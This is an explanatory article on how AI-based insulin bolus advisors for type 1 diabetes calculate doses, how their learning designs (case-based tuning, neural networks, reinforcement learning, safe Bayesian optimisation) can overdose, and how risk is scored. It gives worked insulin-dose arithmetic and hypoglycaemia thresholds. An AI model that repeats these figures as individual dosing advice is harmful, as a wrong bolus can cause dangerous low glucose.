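# Safety of AI-based insulin bolus advisors for type 1 diabetes, and how it is tested

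## How a bolus advisor calculates a dose, and how a wrong dose does harm

A bolus advisor is software that recommends a bolus, a single dose of fast-acting insulin, to a person with diabetes who is about to eat or whose glucose is high. The person can accept, change or ignore the recommendation. A standard calculator works out the dose using a fixed formula and settings that a clinician has chosen. A learning advisor uses machine learning or another AI method to derive its doses or settings from data. Either kind can recommend too much insulin, which may cause dangerously low glucose within hours, or too little, which leaves glucose high.

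*Automated Bolus Calculators*, a 2013 review, traces bolus advisors to a program for a handheld organiser that Gross and colleagues reported in 2003. That program was the prototype for the calculator in Medtronic's insulin pumps. By 2013, every pump on the market had some kind of bolus calculator, and manufacturers had begun to build them into glucose meters for people who inject insulin. Phone apps followed, and some made arithmetic errors.

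### Basal and bolus insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. The person therefore has to take insulin. Between meals and overnight, the liver releases glucose steadily, and a background supply called basal insulin keeps that in check. Basal insulin usually makes up 45% to 60% of an adult's daily insulin, according to *The effect of bolus advisors on glycaemic parameters in adults with diabetes* (den Brok, Svensson and colleagues, 2024). A meal adds far more glucose over a few hours, and a dose of insulin called a bolus covers that.

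People with type 1 diabetes take insulin by injection or by pump. Those on injections take long-acting basal insulin once or twice a day and a fast-acting bolus with meals. A pump holds only fast-acting insulin. It supplies the basal need as a slow flow through a thin tube under the skin and gives a bolus when the user requests one.

Working out each bolus by hand is tedious, and many people guess. In a survey of 331 people with type 1 diabetes, 64% misjudged the insulin they needed for meals (cited in Cavan, Ziegler and colleagues, 2012, *Automated bolus advisor control and usability study (ABACUS)*). Some people also deliberately take too little insulin because they fear low blood sugar.

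### The standard formula

The calculator needs the grams of carbohydrate in the meal and the current glucose. Its settings are a target glucose, a carbohydrate ratio (the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers) and a correction factor (the fall in glucose expected from one unit). It also estimates insulin on board, the insulin from earlier boluses that is still to act. The formula is:

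Dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

For example, a person with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit (U), a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per U and a glucose target of 110 mg/dL is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 200 mg/dL, and they have 1 U of insulin on board, meaning still active from earlier doses. (Dividing mg/dL by 18 gives mmol/L.) The meal requires 60 ÷ 10 = 6 U, and correcting the high glucose requires (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2 U. Subtracting the 1 U on board leaves a dose of 7 U.

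Products put limits on this calculation. *AIDCare*, a 2026 proof of concept for diabetes care software, sets negative results to zero, caps the dose at a maximum, and lets only the clinician change the ratio and the correction factor.

Now suppose the person overestimated the meal and it held only 40 g. The right dose was 5 U, which would have brought glucose to 110 mg/dL. By the formula, the extra 2 U lower it by a further 2 × 45 = 90 mg/dL, to 20 mg/dL, a level at which nobody stays conscious for long. In practice, glucose does not fall that far, because hormones push it back up as it falls and most people feel the low coming and eat. But the extra insulin does lower glucose, and the margin for error is small. With these settings, each gram of error changes the predicted glucose by 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 mg/dL, so an overcount of 9 g, less than the carbohydrate in a slice of bread, is enough to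 bring it from 110 to below 70 mg/dL.

A wrong setting has the same effect as a wrong meal estimate, but it errs in the same direction at every meal, while estimates err high one day and low the next. If the true ratio is 12 g of carbohydrate per unit and the calculator is set to 10, every 60 g meal gets 6 U instead of 5 U, and the extra unit leaves glucose 45 mg/dL too low.

### Timing, and why doses stack

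The formula gives the size of a dose but doesn't account for its timing. According to *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, a bolus normally has its strongest effect after about an hour, then fades over about six hours. Glucose generally peaks one to two hours after the start of a meal, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024). Insulin's effect matches the rise in glucose reasonably well when the dose is taken shortly before eating. The match is worse when the dose is late or the meal is fatty, because fat slows stomach emptying and delays the rise in glucose. Late doses are common. *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a US survey of 3,608 people under 18, of whom 21% took insulin several minutes before eating, 44% as they began, and about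 a third during or after the meal. Those who dosed before the meal had better average glucose, but the survey found no link between timing and severe lows.

Because insulin acts for hours, a correction dose can overlap with earlier doses, which clinicians call stacking. For example, a person who sees 250 mg/dL an hour or two after lunch may take a correction while much of the lunch dose has still to act. Glucose stays high for a while, so the person corrects again, and later in the afternoon the doses act together. For hospital patients, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (2026) recommends waiting more than three hours between a rapid-acting dose and any subsequent correction (grade E).

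The insulin-on-board term guards against stacking, but its accuracy depends on the assumed duration of insulin action. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* assumes that insulin on board declines linearly, so with a duration of 4 hours, a 10 U bolus from 2 hours ago leaves 5 U on board. If the user had entered 3 hours, the pump would count 3.3 U and allow a correction 1.7 U larger, which would lower glucose by another 75 mg/dL at the correction factor of 45. The right duration is hard to know. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* puts the range at 2 to 8 hours and warns that too short a setting raises the risk of low blood glucose. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* notes that there is no agreed standard and that many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short.

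Designs also differ in whether they subtract insulin on board from the whole dose, as *AIDCare* does, or only from the correction, as the tubeless pump does. In the worked dose, both methods give 7 U. But if a person with 3 U on board and a glucose exactly at target is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, the first method gives 3 U and the second gives 6 U. Neither is plainly wrong, because the insulin on board may still be needed to cover earlier food. An evaluator who compares two advisors has to know which rule each one follows.

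Another gap for people on injections is that the software can count only the doses recorded in it. A pen that records and transmits each injection closes this gap, and ConsultantLive's *Diabetes Dialogue 2026 American Diabetes Association Standards of Care* reports that the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards strengthen their support for such pens.

Insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin. To counter an excess, the person can eat or stop a pump's basal flow, though stopping the flow helps slowly. The American Diabetes Association advises most people to take 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate when their glucose is 70 mg/dL or below, check again after 15 minutes and repeat if necessary. In the worked example, the 2 U surplus needs 20 g of carbohydrate to balance it, so one 15 g treatment would not be enough. Glucose can also fall low again after it appears to recover, because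 the insulin is still working.

### What lows and highs do

The American Diabetes Association divides hypoglycaemia into three levels. Level 1 runs from 54 to 69 mg/dL (3.0 to 3.8 mmol/L) and typically causes shaking, sweating and hunger. Level 2 is below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person needs to act at once. Level 3 is any episode, whatever the glucose reading, in which the person's mental or physical state has changed so much that someone else must help. It can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death. Hypoglycaemia can also kill indirectly, by causing a fall or a car crash.

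In some people, the hormonal response to low blood glucose weakens after years of diabetes or repeated lows, so they get no early warning and confusion may be the first sign. A confused person has trouble questioning a dose on a screen. Earlier lows are also among the strongest predictors of later ones, so an advisor that causes frequent mild lows does more harm than each episode alone would suggest.

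Hyperglycaemia means glucose above 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L), and glucose above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) is markedly high. The acute danger is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat and acid builds up in the blood. It develops over hours to days, often after illness or missed insulin. The association cites recent estimates of 44.5 to 82.6 hyperglycaemic crises per 1,000 person-years in type 1 diabetes, and about 0.2% of those admitted to hospital with ketoacidosis die there. Glucose is below 200 mg/dL at presentation in roughly one in ten cases of ketoacidosis, so checking glucose alone can miss it.

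The slower harm is to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Researchers track it with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, the onset and progression of such damage were 50% to 76% lower in people with type 1 diabetes whose treatment held HbA1c near 7% than in those whose HbA1c was held near 9%.

For adults who wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that reports glucose every few minutes, the association turns these dangers into goals for the share of time at each level:

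| Glucose | Goal for most adults |
|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | under 1% of the time |
| Below 70 mg/dL | under 4% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (time in range) | over 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | under 25% |
| Above 250 mg/dL | under 5% |

The goals allow far more time high than low, and the worked dose shows why. If the meal had instead held 80 g of carbohydrate and the person had entered 60, the dose would be 2 U too small and the calculated glucose would end at 200 mg/dL, where it started. A reading a few hours later would show the high glucose, and another bolus would correct it. A dose 2 U too large may make the person collapse before the next reading. One missed correction seldom injures anybody, but one large overdose can. Underdosing does harm when it is repeated over years or when it leaves the person with almost no insulin. A safety score that treats equal distances above and below target as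 equally bad can therefore rank a more dangerous advisor above a safer one.

### What standard calculators achieve

By this measure, the standard calculator has shown a modest benefit. Den Brok and colleagues reviewed 18 randomised trials with 1,645 adults, 92% of whom had type 1 diabetes. In the ten trials they could pool, HbA1c ended 0.11 percentage points lower with an advisor than with standard treatment (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is equivalent to about 3 mg/dL of average glucose, less than clinicians usually consider worthwhile. Advisor users were more satisfied with their treatment, but time in range did not differ between the groups.

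There is little evidence on whether standard calculators affect lows, the outcome that matters most here. The pooled trials showed no significant difference in the number of hypoglycaemic events, but only five trials reported usable counts, and they defined an event in different ways. An index of low-glucose risk improved slightly. HbA1c does not show lows because it reflects average glucose. The trials do not show that standard calculators cause extra lows, but they could easily have missed a small increase.

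In ABACUS, one of the larger trials, Cavan and colleagues planned to recruit 226 adults in the UK and Germany who took several injections a day and had HbA1c above 7.5%, and to assign half of them at random to a Roche glucose meter with a built-in advisor. Both groups would get the same training in carbohydrate counting and the same frequent adjustment of their settings for six months. This makes the comparison fair, but it also gives participants far more clinical attention than most users receive. The planners sized the trial to detect a difference of 0.5 points in HbA1c, more than four times what den Brok and colleagues later found across trials. Roche had an interest in the result. Its employees co-wrote the protocol, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ACCU-CHEK® Aviva Expert Study* lists the company as sponsor.

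Later trials are consistent with these findings. In the 2024 DIET-CARB trial, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Dietary Educational Approaches for Carbohydrate Counting*, carbohydrate counting with a calculator app did not improve HbA1c more than standard care at six months. Only 60% of the app group used it several times a day, and 36% had stopped using it by the follow-up.

Bolus advisors' weak results are due partly to people not using them, and more to bad inputs. Den Brok and colleagues cite a carbohydrate-counting test on which people with type 1 diabetes scored 59% on average. The formula also ignores fat, protein, exercise, sleep and illness, and even a perfect bolus cannot correct a wrong basal dose. *Automated Bolus Calculators* describes how clinicians find the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor by trial and error. These settings stay fixed in the device while the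 person's insulin sensitivity changes from day to day.

This is the case for learning advisors. The 2013 review reports that people on pumps tend to respond to similar meals in consistent, individual ways, which software can learn. A 2025 trial, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, gives the case some support. Over 12 weeks, HbA1c barely changed with a fixed calculator, from 8.6% to 8.5%, and fell to 8.1% with software that revised doses weekly, including basal insulin. Some advocates are involved in building these systems. The team behind the 2013 review was developing one, and a European project to create an AI dosing tool funded the work of den Brok and colleagues. Learning also doesn't correct every fault listed above, since even an advisor with a well-tuned ratio still relies on whatever carbohydrate figure the user enters.

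### Advice and automated delivery

An advisor only recommends a dose, whereas in automated insulin delivery a pump adjusts insulin automatically from CGM readings. A typical system, described in a trial registered with the Australian and New Zealand registry (ANZCTR), calculates and delivers basal insulin every five minutes but leaves the user to start meal boluses. Some systems automate more. Control-IQ+ also gives correction boluses with minimal input from the user, according to the American College of Physicians (2025).

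An automated system delivers insulin without asking the user to approve each dose, but it gives small amounts and can reduce them minutes later if glucose falls. A bolus advisor's error affects one large dose, and the only check on it is the user, who may be tired, hurried or already have low glucose.

Automated insulin delivery has the stronger results. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a randomised trial from December 2025, found that it lowered HbA1c by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did among people who started above 8.0%. Among those who started at or below 8.0%, it cut time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points. According to ConsultantLive, the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards also widen access by no longer requiring tests for C-peptide (a marker of the body's own insulin production) and autoantibodies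 before a person can have a pump or an automated system.

Advisors remain the main form of dosing software for people who inject, and many automated pumps still include a bolus calculator. The Omnipod 5 still uses a carbohydrate ratio, correction factor and target that the user sets, as *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* explains. It then raises the suggested bolus by up to 30% if glucose is rising, or cuts it by up to 100% if glucose is falling. The CamAPS FX system uses two estimates of insulin duration at once. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the user sets the displayed duration to anything from 2 to 8 hours, while the control algorithm learns its own value and adjusts it automatically.

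## How learning advisors choose a dose, and the hazard in each design

Some learning advisors keep the standard formula and learn its settings. Others learn the dose directly, or learn to forecast glucose and search for the dose with the best forecast. The design affects how large a dosing error can get and whether a clinician can spot it before the patient injects the insulin.

### Case-based reasoning with run-to-run adjustment

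The Advanced Bolus Calculator for Diabetes (ABC4D), from Imperial College London, keeps the standard formula but stores separate settings for each kind of meal, such as breakfast after exercise. It combines case-based reasoning, which applies the solution to a similar past problem, with run-to-run control, which adjusts a repeated action based on the previous result.

*Enhancing Automatic Closed-Loop Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Herrero, Bondia and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Each stored case holds a description of a meal, the settings used and the glucose that followed. When the user asks for a dose, the software retrieves the closest case and puts its settings into the formula. If that case is a different kind of meal, the software first makes the settings more cautious, for example by raising the ratio and the correction factor by 30%. With a ratio of 10 g per unit,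 the formula gives 6 U for a familiar 60 g meal and 60 ÷ 13 = 4.6 U for an unfamiliar one.

The software later revises the settings using the lowest CGM reading between 2 and 5 hours after the meal. A reading between 80 and 120 mg/dL changes nothing. Otherwise the software works out how much more insulin would have brought that reading to the target, and which ratio would have given that dose. For a meal that starts at the target glucose with no insulin on board:

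Extra insulin = (lowest glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

New ratio = carbohydrate ÷ (dose + extra insulin)

The person in the earlier example has a ratio of 10, a correction factor of 45 and a target of 110 mg/dL. They eat 60 g, take 6 U, and their glucose falls to 65 mg/dL. The extra insulin needed is (65 − 110) ÷ 45 = −1 U, so the new ratio is 60 ÷ (6 − 1) = 12 and the next 60 g meal gets 5 U. The correction factor rises in proportion, to 54. To reduce the effect of outliers, the 2017 version averages two successive revisions with the current ratio, so two identical lows would give (12 + 12 + 10) ÷ 3 = 11.3.

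Reddy, Pesl and colleagues report the first home study of ABC4D in *Clinical safety and feasibility of the Advanced Bolus Calculator*. The revisions happened once a week, and they limited each change to 20% of the existing ratio and set a maximum dose. The study team approved or declined every change by hand.

Torrent-Fontbona and López describe a related advisor from PEPPER, a European project, in *Personalised Adaptive CBR Bolus Recommender System for Type 1 Diabetes*. It compares meals by hour of the day, carbohydrate, recent exercise from an activity tracker and the exercise the user expects to do. It then averages the ratios from the most similar cases, giving closer matches more weight. For example, two cases with ratios of 10 and 14 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give (0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 14) ÷ 1.5 = 11.6. Each revision moves the ratio only a fifth of the way to the proposed value, so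 a proposed change from 10 to 12 moves it to 10.4.

PEPPER's revision also adjusts the ratio to bring the lowest glucose reading after a meal to a lower limit instead of to the target. If the user and clinician set that limit at 80 mg/dL, a meal with a lowest reading of exactly 110 counts as underdosed, and the ratio drops from 10 to 9.8. Repeated revisions push the lowest reading towards 80, only 10 mg/dL above the threshold for hypoglycaemia. For the person in the example, about 2 g of carbohydrate changes glucose by that much.

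These designs characteristically fail by changing the ratio in response to an error the ratio didn't cause. Suppose the person enters 60 g but eats 72 g. The 6 U dose is 1.2 U too small, and glucose gets no lower than 164 mg/dL. ABC4D's revision then sets the ratio to 60 ÷ 7.2 = 8.3, which the 20% limit allows. At the next 60 g meal that the person counts correctly, the dose is 7.2 U and glucose falls to 56 mg/dL. Averaging over several meals helps if the miscounts vary. But someone who always undercounts ends up with a ratio that fits the undercount, and overdoses when they enter the correct figure from a packet.

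Reddy and colleagues left out meals followed within four hours by a snack or a correction bolus, because the glucose curve no longer reflected the meal dose alone. They kept meals where the snack coincided with low glucose, assuming the person was treating it. That assumption is sensible, but the snack hides how far glucose would have fallen. If a person eats at 68 mg/dL and their glucose falls only to 65, it might have reached 40 without the snack, but the software adjusts the dose only for a low of 65. The method also assumes that the basal insulin dose is correct. If it is too high, the software reduces meal doses to compensate.

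With automated delivery, the pump can correct a poor bolus before it shows in the lowest reading. For that setting, Herrero and colleagues kept the original rule for lows. When the lowest reading is in or above the target band, their software counts the insulin that the pump added while glucose was high, up to 20% of the bolus, and adds that amount to future meal doses.

### Regression and neural networks

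A regression model or neural network can predict the dose directly from the situation at the meal. The main difficulty is that training requires example meals for which the right dose is known. A simulator can find that dose by running the same meal many times with different doses, but a real meal happens once, with one dose, and nobody knows what another dose would have done.

Noaro (2022), in *Machine Learning Based Techniques for the Design of Personalized Insulin Bolus Calculators*, used simulated meals. The models range from linear regression to ensembles of decision trees, and their inputs include the meal's carbohydrate, the current glucose, its rate of change and the patient's own settings. The rate of change matters because the standard formula gives the same dose whether glucose is rising or falling. In one simulated meal of 60 g of carbohydrate, with glucose at 160 mg/dL and falling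 by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, the best dose was 1.89 U. The standard formula gave 3.62 U and one of the linear models gave 1.94 U. In a simulated meal of 30 g, with glucose at 100 mg/dL and rising by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, the best dose was 2.80 U. The formula gave 0.72 U and the linear model gave 2.74 U.

In the second example, the model's dose is nearly four times the formula's, and much of the difference comes from the glucose trend. If a sensor fault produced the rise, the user would take about 2 U too much insulin, enough to lower glucose by about 90 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit. The model also learned the best doses for virtual patients in a noise-free simulator, so its accuracy for a real person depends on how well the simulator resembles them.

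Other researchers train on real records. In *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*, Beauchamp, Bunescu and colleagues (2021) used the OhioT1DM dataset, which covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes who wore pumps and CGMs for eight weeks. They trained recurrent neural networks, which process readings in order. The inputs are six hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data, the planned meal, and a glucose level at some time between 30 and 90 minutes after the bolus. During training, that level is the one the person actually reached, and the network learns to reproduce the bolus they took. In use, the person enters the level they want instead. The researchers first trained a network on all 12 people, then continued training it on each individual.

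The right dose is unknown, so the network is trained on the doses people chose in the past. It can therefore learn their mistakes. The participants had overridden about a fifth of their calculators' recommendations, and one never used the calculator. Training minimises the squared error in units, so a dose 2 U too large is penalised as much as one 2 U too small.

The choice of glucose target creates a second hazard. Reaching 110 mg/dL an hour after eating takes enough insulin to flatten the post-meal peak, and much of that insulin will still be acting after the meal has been absorbed. If a user chose that target, even a network that had learned the effect of insulin perfectly would recommend too much. Meal timing in the training data is also more regular than in real life. Because self-reported meal times were unreliable, Beauchamp and colleagues moved each meal that had a bolus to exactly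 10 minutes after the bolus, so the network never trains on a late dose.

A more cautious approach is to start from the formula and learn only a correction. In *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, from 2025, the advisor computes the standard dose, predicts whether a low or a high will follow, and adjusts the dose accordingly. A false warning of a high is more dangerous than a false warning of a low, because it adds insulin the person does not need, while the other leaves glucose higher than necessary for a few hours. The advisor's starting formula also has no insulin-on-board term, so the later steps have to protect against stacking.

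### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring the results of its choices, so the training data doesn't have to include the right dose for each meal. The designer defines a state (the information available when choosing), a set of actions (what the software may do) and a reward (the score for the result). Through repeated trials, usually on virtual patients, the software learns which action in each state leads to the highest total reward.

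Sun, Jankovic and colleagues (2019), in *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning*, describe a system for pump users called ABBA. Its state is a summary of the previous day: how far the high readings lay above 150 mg/dL on average, and how far the low ones lay below 90. Its action is a percentage change to the basal rate and to the carbohydrate ratios for breakfast, lunch and dinner. In place of a reward it has a cost to minimise, with both terms scaled from 0 to 1:

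Cost = 1 × highs + 10 × lows

ABBA is an actor-critic method. One part of the software, the critic, estimates the long-run penalty under the current rule for changing settings, and another part, the actor, adjusts the rule to reduce that penalty. The software also adds a small random change to the settings, which is larger after a bad day, to test whether other settings work better. No setting can change by more than 5% a day. Basal insulin and meal doses can't both rise or both fall on the same day, so after a low the software may cut the basal rate and leave the meal doses unchanged.

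The tenfold weight on lows protects only against lows that a reading records. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Insulin Advisor for Individuals with Type 1 Diabetes* (Sun, Jankovic and Mougiakakou, 2019) describes a version for people who inject insulin. It uses four finger-prick readings a day, before each meal and at bedtime. If a person has a low two hours after lunch and treats it with juice, it may not show up in those readings. If so, the advisor chooses the next day's settings without accounting for it.

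A deep Q-network outputs units instead. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, built one from the OhioT1DM data. The state covers the past two hours of glucose, insulin, meals and activity, and the actions are fixed doses such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 U. A neural network estimates a value, Q, for each dose:

Q(state, dose) = reward now + γ × highest Q in the next state

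γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later results. The software recommends the dose with the highest Q.

Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so a dose the software has seldom tried can look better than it is. More training reduces the problem. Taku and colleagues trained for only 10 rounds because of limited computing power, and plan at least 300 in future work. To reduce this bias, Noaro's thesis uses double deep Q-learning, in which one network picks the dose and another estimates its value. The software trains first on a group of virtual patients and then on the individual. The two-hour window is another weakness, because a bolus from three hours ago may still be acting. Taku and colleagues tested an added penalty to discourage stacking doses.

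The reward can also cause overdosing. Suppose the person in the earlier example has a glucose of 110 mg/dL and enters 60 g of carbohydrate for a meal that may contain 45, 60 or 75 g. The software can recommend 5 or 6 U.

| Carbohydrate eaten | Chance | Glucose after 5 U | Glucose after 6 U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 g | 20% | 88 mg/dL | 43 mg/dL |
| 60 g | 50% | 155 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| 75 g | 30% | 223 mg/dL | 178 mg/dL |

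If the reward is 1 for glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and −1 for anything outside, 6 U scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and 5 U scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The software therefore recommends 6 U, which gives the person a one in five chance of falling to 43 mg/dL. If a low scores −10 instead, 6 U averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, 5 U still averages 0.4, and the software recommends 5 U. The recommendation changes once the penalty for a low is more than twice the penalty for a high. Below that ratio, more training doesn't help, because 6 U has the higher average score.

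If the penalty for low glucose is large enough, the software leaves glucose high at most meals. The penalty should also increase the further glucose falls. A flat penalty scores 43 mg/dL the same as 69 mg/dL, although the first is a medical emergency and the second can be treated with a snack.

Taku and colleagues give points for glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and take them away outside that range. One version penalises lows more than highs. Even this version can give full points when glucose is in range but may soon fall too low. In one of their examples, glucose is 80 mg/dL an hour after the last dose and the reward is 10, the maximum, although much of the dose has yet to act and a clinician would probably want the person to eat something.

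Basu, Kondrup and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use a more detailed reward in a system for automated delivery:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100 to 150 mg/dL | 10 |
| Below 100 and not clearly rising | −1 |
| Above 150 and rising | −1 |
| Below 70 or above 200 | −100, and the trial ends |

The reward also subtracts 0.1 times the square of the dose. Unlike the flat reward, this one penalizes glucose below 100 mg/dL before a low begins, but it subtracts the same 100 points at 65 mg/dL as at 205 mg/dL. The penalty on insulin is weak. The largest adult dose, 2.5 U, loses about 0.6 of a point, while a reading in the target zone earns 10. Later results are discounted by a factor (γ) of 0.99 per nine-minute step, so a low three hours after a dose counts for only 82% of its full weight.

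Basu and colleagues use a model-based method. The software first learns to forecast a patient's glucose, then trains its dosing rule on both real results and forecasts, so it has to try fewer risky doses on the patient. A new patient has little data, so the software starts with a forecasting model from an earlier patient who responds to insulin in a similar way. If the match is poor and the new patient is more sensitive to insulin than the earlier one, the forecasts will show too few lows and the software will learn to give too much insulin. Errors also build up, because each nine-minute forecast is used to make the next, out to 45 minutes. Basu and colleagues argue that the resulting curves stay physiologically plausible if each step is accurate enough, but a plausible curve can still lead the software to choose the wrong dose.

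The designers kept the doses small because letting the system give large ones could be fatal. A bolus advisor for someone who injects can't be limited this way, because it has to recommend all 6 U at once. Small doses are only a partial safeguard, since 2.5 U every nine minutes adds up to more than 16 U in an hour.

### Forecasting glucose for each candidate dose

Software can forecast the glucose curve for each possible dose and pick the dose with the best curve, instead of learning a dosing rule. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design of this kind for people who inject insulin. The inputs are two hours of glucose readings, the amount of carbohydrate and a candidate dose. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, forecasts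 glucose every 15 minutes for the next two hours. The researchers constrain it so that more insulin always lowers the forecast.

The software compares each forecast with a target curve that rises to 160 mg/dL about an hour after the dose and returns to 140 mg/dL by two hours. It penalizes a forecast below the curve up to five times as heavily as one the same distance above it. When the forecast is uncertain, it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so it tends to avoid doses whose effects it can't predict well. It also penalizes departures from the last dose for the same type of meal, and it keeps each new dose within 3 U of that one and below 20 U. Finally, it applies an insulin-on-board limit.

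The software's doses can be only as good as its forecasts, and choosing the dose with the best forecast makes forecast errors matter more. If the model underestimates how much some doses lower glucose, those doses will look safer than they are, and the software may choose one of them. The forecast also covers only two hours, so a low three or four hours after the meal does not count against the dose. The target of 140 mg/dL at two hours leaves some room for glucose to fall later, but whether it leaves enough depends on how much insulin is still acting.

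The 3 U rule can also cause an overdose. Suppose yesterday's dinner had 100 g of carbohydrate and needed 10 U, and today's has 40 g and needs 4 U. Taken literally, the rule allows nothing below 7 U, and the extra 3 U would lower glucose by 135 mg/dL. The insulin-on-board limit might not help if the person has taken no recent insulin. A limit on changes to the carbohydrate ratio avoids this problem because the dose still shrinks with the meal.

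### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best value by trying one value at a time and using the results to choose the next. The safe version tries only values it estimates to be safe. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) applies the safe version to meal doses, with no prior data on the patient and no carbohydrate ratio.

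The software's inputs are the glucose level before the meal and the meal's size, from small to extra large. After each meal, it records the highest glucose level, which it is designed to reduce, and whether glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. It fits a Gaussian process to each result. A dose belongs to the safe set if the predicted lowest glucose, minus a margin for uncertainty, is at least 70 mg/dL.

Suppose the model predicts a lowest glucose of 120 ± 15 mg/dL after 4 U, 95 ± 20 after 5 U and 80 ± 25 after 6 U. With a margin of one standard deviation, the cautious estimates are 105, 75 and 55, so the software can try up to 5 U. If 5 U turns out well, the uncertainty about 6 U shrinks and that dose may enter the safe set. A log barrier term also penalises doses close to the edge of the safe set. The size of the safe set, not a fixed percentage, limits how fast the dose can grow.

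Krishnamoorthy and Doyle prove that the chosen doses avoid lows with high probability if the true response stays within the model's error margin. Exercise, illness or a bad infusion site can break that assumption by making a dose act differently than it did last week. If the margin is one standard deviation and errors are normally distributed, a dose at the edge of the safe set still has about a 16% chance of causing a low. Coarse meal sizes add to the risk, because if two "large" meals differ by 20 g of carbohydrate and get the same dose, the resulting glucose levels differ by 90 mg/dL.

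When the safe set is empty, the software recommends no insulin, which the researchers treat as safe but not ideal. Skipping the bolus is safe with respect to low glucose, but for the person in the example, a 60 g meal without one would raise glucose by about 270 mg/dL, and a few such meals in a row could make them ill.

### Tuning settings or giving units

ABC4D, PEPPER and ABBA change the settings and leave the dose to the formula. The other main designs output units, or adjust the formula's dose at each meal. Published limits make it possible to compare how far one bad update could move the dose for a 60 g meal that needs 6 U:

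| Design | What changes | Limit on one update | Largest dose for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D pilot | Carbohydrate ratio, weekly | 20% | 7.5 U |
| ABBA | Ratios and basal rate, daily | 5% | 6.3 U |
| Cai and colleagues | The dose, each meal | 3 U | 9 U |

The last row assumes that the previous dose for that meal was also 6 U. The surplus insulin would lower glucose by about 68 mg/dL with ABC4D, 14 mg/dL with ABBA and 135 mg/dL with the design of Cai and colleagues.

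Small updates add up, however. Seven daily cuts of 5% would lower ABBA's ratio from 10 to 7.0 and raise the dose to 8.6 U, a larger change than ABC4D's weekly limit allows. Tuning protects users by leaving time to catch this drift, but a wrong setting affects every meal until somebody notices or the software corrects it. A direct model, by contrast, may make one large error and get the next meal right.

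When an advisor updates a calculator's settings, a clinician can check the change. They can compare a breakfast ratio of 8 with last month's 10, ask what changed and refuse the update. Reddy and colleagues ran their pilot this way. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* describes Canadian software that likewise leaves the mealtime arithmetic to an ordinary calculator with programmed settings. A neural network that recommends 7 U gives the clinician no such intermediate figure to check. Taku and colleagues add methods called SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. These can show that the software is relying on something odd, but they don't establish that 7 U is right.

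Tuning also needs less data. Torrent-Fontbona and López point out that a system that outputs doses needs examples covering the possible combinations of meal and glucose, while a ratio carries over from a 40 g meal to an 80 g one. But tuning doesn't correct for what the formula leaves out, such as the glucose trend. In Noaro's example with falling glucose, the formula gave nearly twice the best dose, even though the patient's settings may have been correct. A learned correction with a tight limit is a reasonable compromise, since it can respond to the trend while the formula supplies most of the dose.

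An advisor can also use learning outside the dose calculation. *AIDCare* uses AI to estimate carbohydrate from photographs, asks the person to confirm the figure and then applies the fixed formula. If the person confirms a wrong estimate, the error still passes into the dose.

Designers often count on the user to catch a bad dose, but users seldom change the recommended dose. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, the typical user among 25 participants took about 90% of boluses exactly as recommended. The OhioT1DM participants overrode the calculator more often, changing about one in five recommended doses. Neither figure measures how often people catch a dangerous dose, because most of the recommendations were presumably reasonable. But when an advisor recommends a dose at each meal, no clinician checks it before the injection, so the design depends on the user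 far more than one whose settings someone reviews each week.

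## Scoring the risk of low and high glucose

To compare these designs, an evaluator needs numbers that describe what happened after each dose. These are calculated from a glucose trace, the series of readings from a CGM or a finger-prick meter. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* (Williams, Rand and colleagues, 2026) counted 36 ways to summarise a trace. Switching from one common measure to another can change which of two doses appears safer.

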